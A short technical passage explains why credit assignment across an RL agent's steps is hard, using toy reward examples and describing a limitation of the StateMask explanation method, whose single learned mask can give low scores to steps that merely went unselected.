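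Even with exact returns, dividing credit among steps is as hard as dividing it among the regions of a photograph. If an agent earns 10 points only when it gets three actions right, spoiling any one of them loses all 10, so testing them one at a time assigns 30 points of credit in total. If the agent can recover from any single mistake but not from three in a row, every step scores zero when tested alone.

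StateMask works better than single-step tests for an agent that can recover from single mistakes, because it randomises the agent's actions at many steps in the same episode and must leave enough steps unchanged to preserve the agent's reward. But many different sets of unchanged steps may preserve the reward equally well, and the trained mask represents only one of them. A step may therefore get a low score only because the mask left a different step unchanged.
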